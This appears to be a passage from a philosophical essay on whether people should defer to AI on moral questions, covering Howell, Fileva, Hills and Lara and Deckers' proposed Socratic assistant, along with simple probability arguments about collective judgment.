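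Howell imagines an app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. One of his characters, Gary, wants to do the right thing but distrusts his intuitions. He also fears that if he studied ethics, he would make some subtle mistake and defend it brilliantly. So he follows whatever answer the app gives. Howell finds Gary troubling but admits that Gary is being rather responsible, given how little he trusts his own ability.

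The best reason to defer is that other people suffer if the decision is wrong. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, thinks people should normally settle moral questions for themselves. But she accepts David Enoch's argument that, when the stakes are high, getting the answer right can matter more than whatever is wrong with deferring. Rodríguez-López and Rueda add that someone whose only moral concern is to increase her own understanding is as much at fault as someone who doesn't care about understanding at all. If treating the man with dementia was right, a doctor who let him die because she wanted to work out the answer herself would be an example of the first fault.

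### The case against deferring

Hills thinks people have strong reasons not to defer to others on moral questions, because good character and morally worthy action require moral understanding. Fileva replies that people often trust their own intuitions without understanding them. Few can say why pushing a man off a footbridge seems worse than diverting a trolley towards him, yet hardly anyone objects when people rely on that intuition. So a lack of understanding can't be the whole problem with deferring.

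Some philosophers appeal instead to autonomy, or governing oneself. But Gary chose to consult the app and can stop, so he still governs himself in one sense, which Fileva calls indirect autonomy. Fileva notes that people who follow their own unexplained intuitions also have only indirect autonomy.

Howell's own objection concerns virtue. Suppose someone who is indifferent to opera learns from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great work. He may know that it is great without enjoying it or wanting to hear it again. Likewise, someone who learns only from an app that suffering is bad may not be moved by it. His new belief isn't connected to his feelings, his motives or his other beliefs, so he may not notice when it conflicts with something else he thinks. Howell says this is a defect in the person, but that deferring may still be right. The defect seems a good reason for Gary to work on his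 character, but it doesn't seem to justify the committee giving a patient the wrong treatment.

People who defer may also lose the skill of judging. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) repeats the worry that leaving moral decisions to AI could make people's moral faculties waste away. Rodríguez-López and Rueda answer that no data support this, and that people might learn from the advice. But Rueda conceded in an interview for Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023) that depending on such systems could erode moral skills. The experiment with logic puzzles gives weak support to that worry.

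A committee could judge 40 new cases without the AI once a year to check whether it is losing its skill. It could also treat disagreements with the AI as lessons, as Yang recommends in *Against Moral Deference* (2026). Yang argues that because an AI can't bear responsibility for a decision, people have a decisive reason to keep the final say.

Fileva thinks the other accounts overlook the community. In the modern West, she argues, people expect everyone to help work out what is right, much as they expect everyone to take part in politics. If they all relied on one authority, nobody would be able to notice its mistakes. She quotes Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's judgment for years and finds at the end that he can't even say he made his own mistakes.

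Her argument is especially important if millions of people consult the same AI. Suppose 101 people vote on a moral question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead copy an AI that is right 80% of the time, each person judges better than before, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

Real people share many prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent and 98% is too high. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and copying the AI would help enormously. The men who saw nothing wrong with spending their wives' savings were in that position. So the case for deferring to the AI is strongest when a whole society is wrong, but then the AI's best verdicts would count as errors by that society's standards.

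*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends the middle position that people should treat an AI's answer as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own judgment. Suppose a doctor is 70% confident that she should respect the man's old instructions and withhold antibiotics, but the AI says to treat him. If the AI is right about 80% of such cases, and its mistakes are independent of hers, her confidence should fall to 37%. If the AI is right about only 60%, it should fall to 61%, and she should keep her original view. Her decision therefore depends on the AI's accuracy on contested cases, which a test on settled cases doesn't measure.

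### An assistant that only asks questions

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes an AI that would give no verdicts, so nobody could defer to it. Lara and Deckers reject AI that makes moral decisions for people, and are also dissatisfied with AI that works out what a user's own values imply, because the user would only have to accept or reject its advice. If the machine stopped working, they say, the user's decisions might be little better than at the start. The teaching test takes the AI away to check whether the user's own judgment has improved.

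Their assistant would question users about their answers. It would check the facts they rely on, point out vague words and faulty logic, and tell them what the main ethical theories imply. It could also warn them when they were too tired or hungry to think well. If a doctor said he had lied to spare his patient distress, the assistant might ask how he knew the truth would distress her, and whether he would accept the same excuse from his accountant. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that AI can improve people morally more effectively than human teaching only if it aims to strengthen their capacity to decide reflectively, and not to influence their behaviour directly.

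Lara and Deckers describe an early program that worked somewhat like this. It was about Dax Cowart, who suffered terrible burns in an accident and demanded that his doctors stop treating him. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. Every so often the program asked whether the doctors should do as Cowart wished, then presented information that might make users reconsider.

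Rodríguez-López and Rueda argue that the Socratic assistant would be a moral expert. They adopt a definition on which an expert either knows what people ought to do or can at least help them see more clearly what they have good moral reasons to do, perhaps by questioning them. The assistant could give that help whether or not it understood anything. But the definition is broad, since a well-chosen list of printed questions might also meet it.

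The assistant could take a version of the teaching test, with a comparison group that works through a fixed list of questions. If the assistant's learners did better, that would be some evidence of judgment, because seeing which question a particular doctor needs to hear takes judgment. But the assistant would give no verdicts for learners to imitate or for the committee to trust. The result would support using the assistant as a teacher, and the committee would still have to decide about the antibiotics itself.

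Learners might also do worse with questions than with explanations. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* holds that an assistant can make people morally better only by explicitly showing them correct and convincing moral reasoning. Questions are not always neutral, either. Asking the doctor what his patient lost by not knowing the truth comes close to telling him that he was wrong. Lara and Deckers would also let the assistant point out when a user departs from common sense or the law. In 1750, when the law generally gave a wife's savings to her husband, such an assistant would have prompted anyone who defended her right to them to reconsider.

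Experimenters could still use a Socratic assistant to learn something about an AI's verdicts. Before the lessons, they would ask the same model for its verdict on every held-out case and hide the answers from the learners. If the learners then became more accurate and also moved towards the hidden verdicts on contested cases, copying couldn't explain the change, but leading questions might. To check for this, experimenters could ask people who hadn't seen the verdicts to read the conversations and guess them. If the readers guessed no better than chance, the questions probably hadn't revealed the verdicts.
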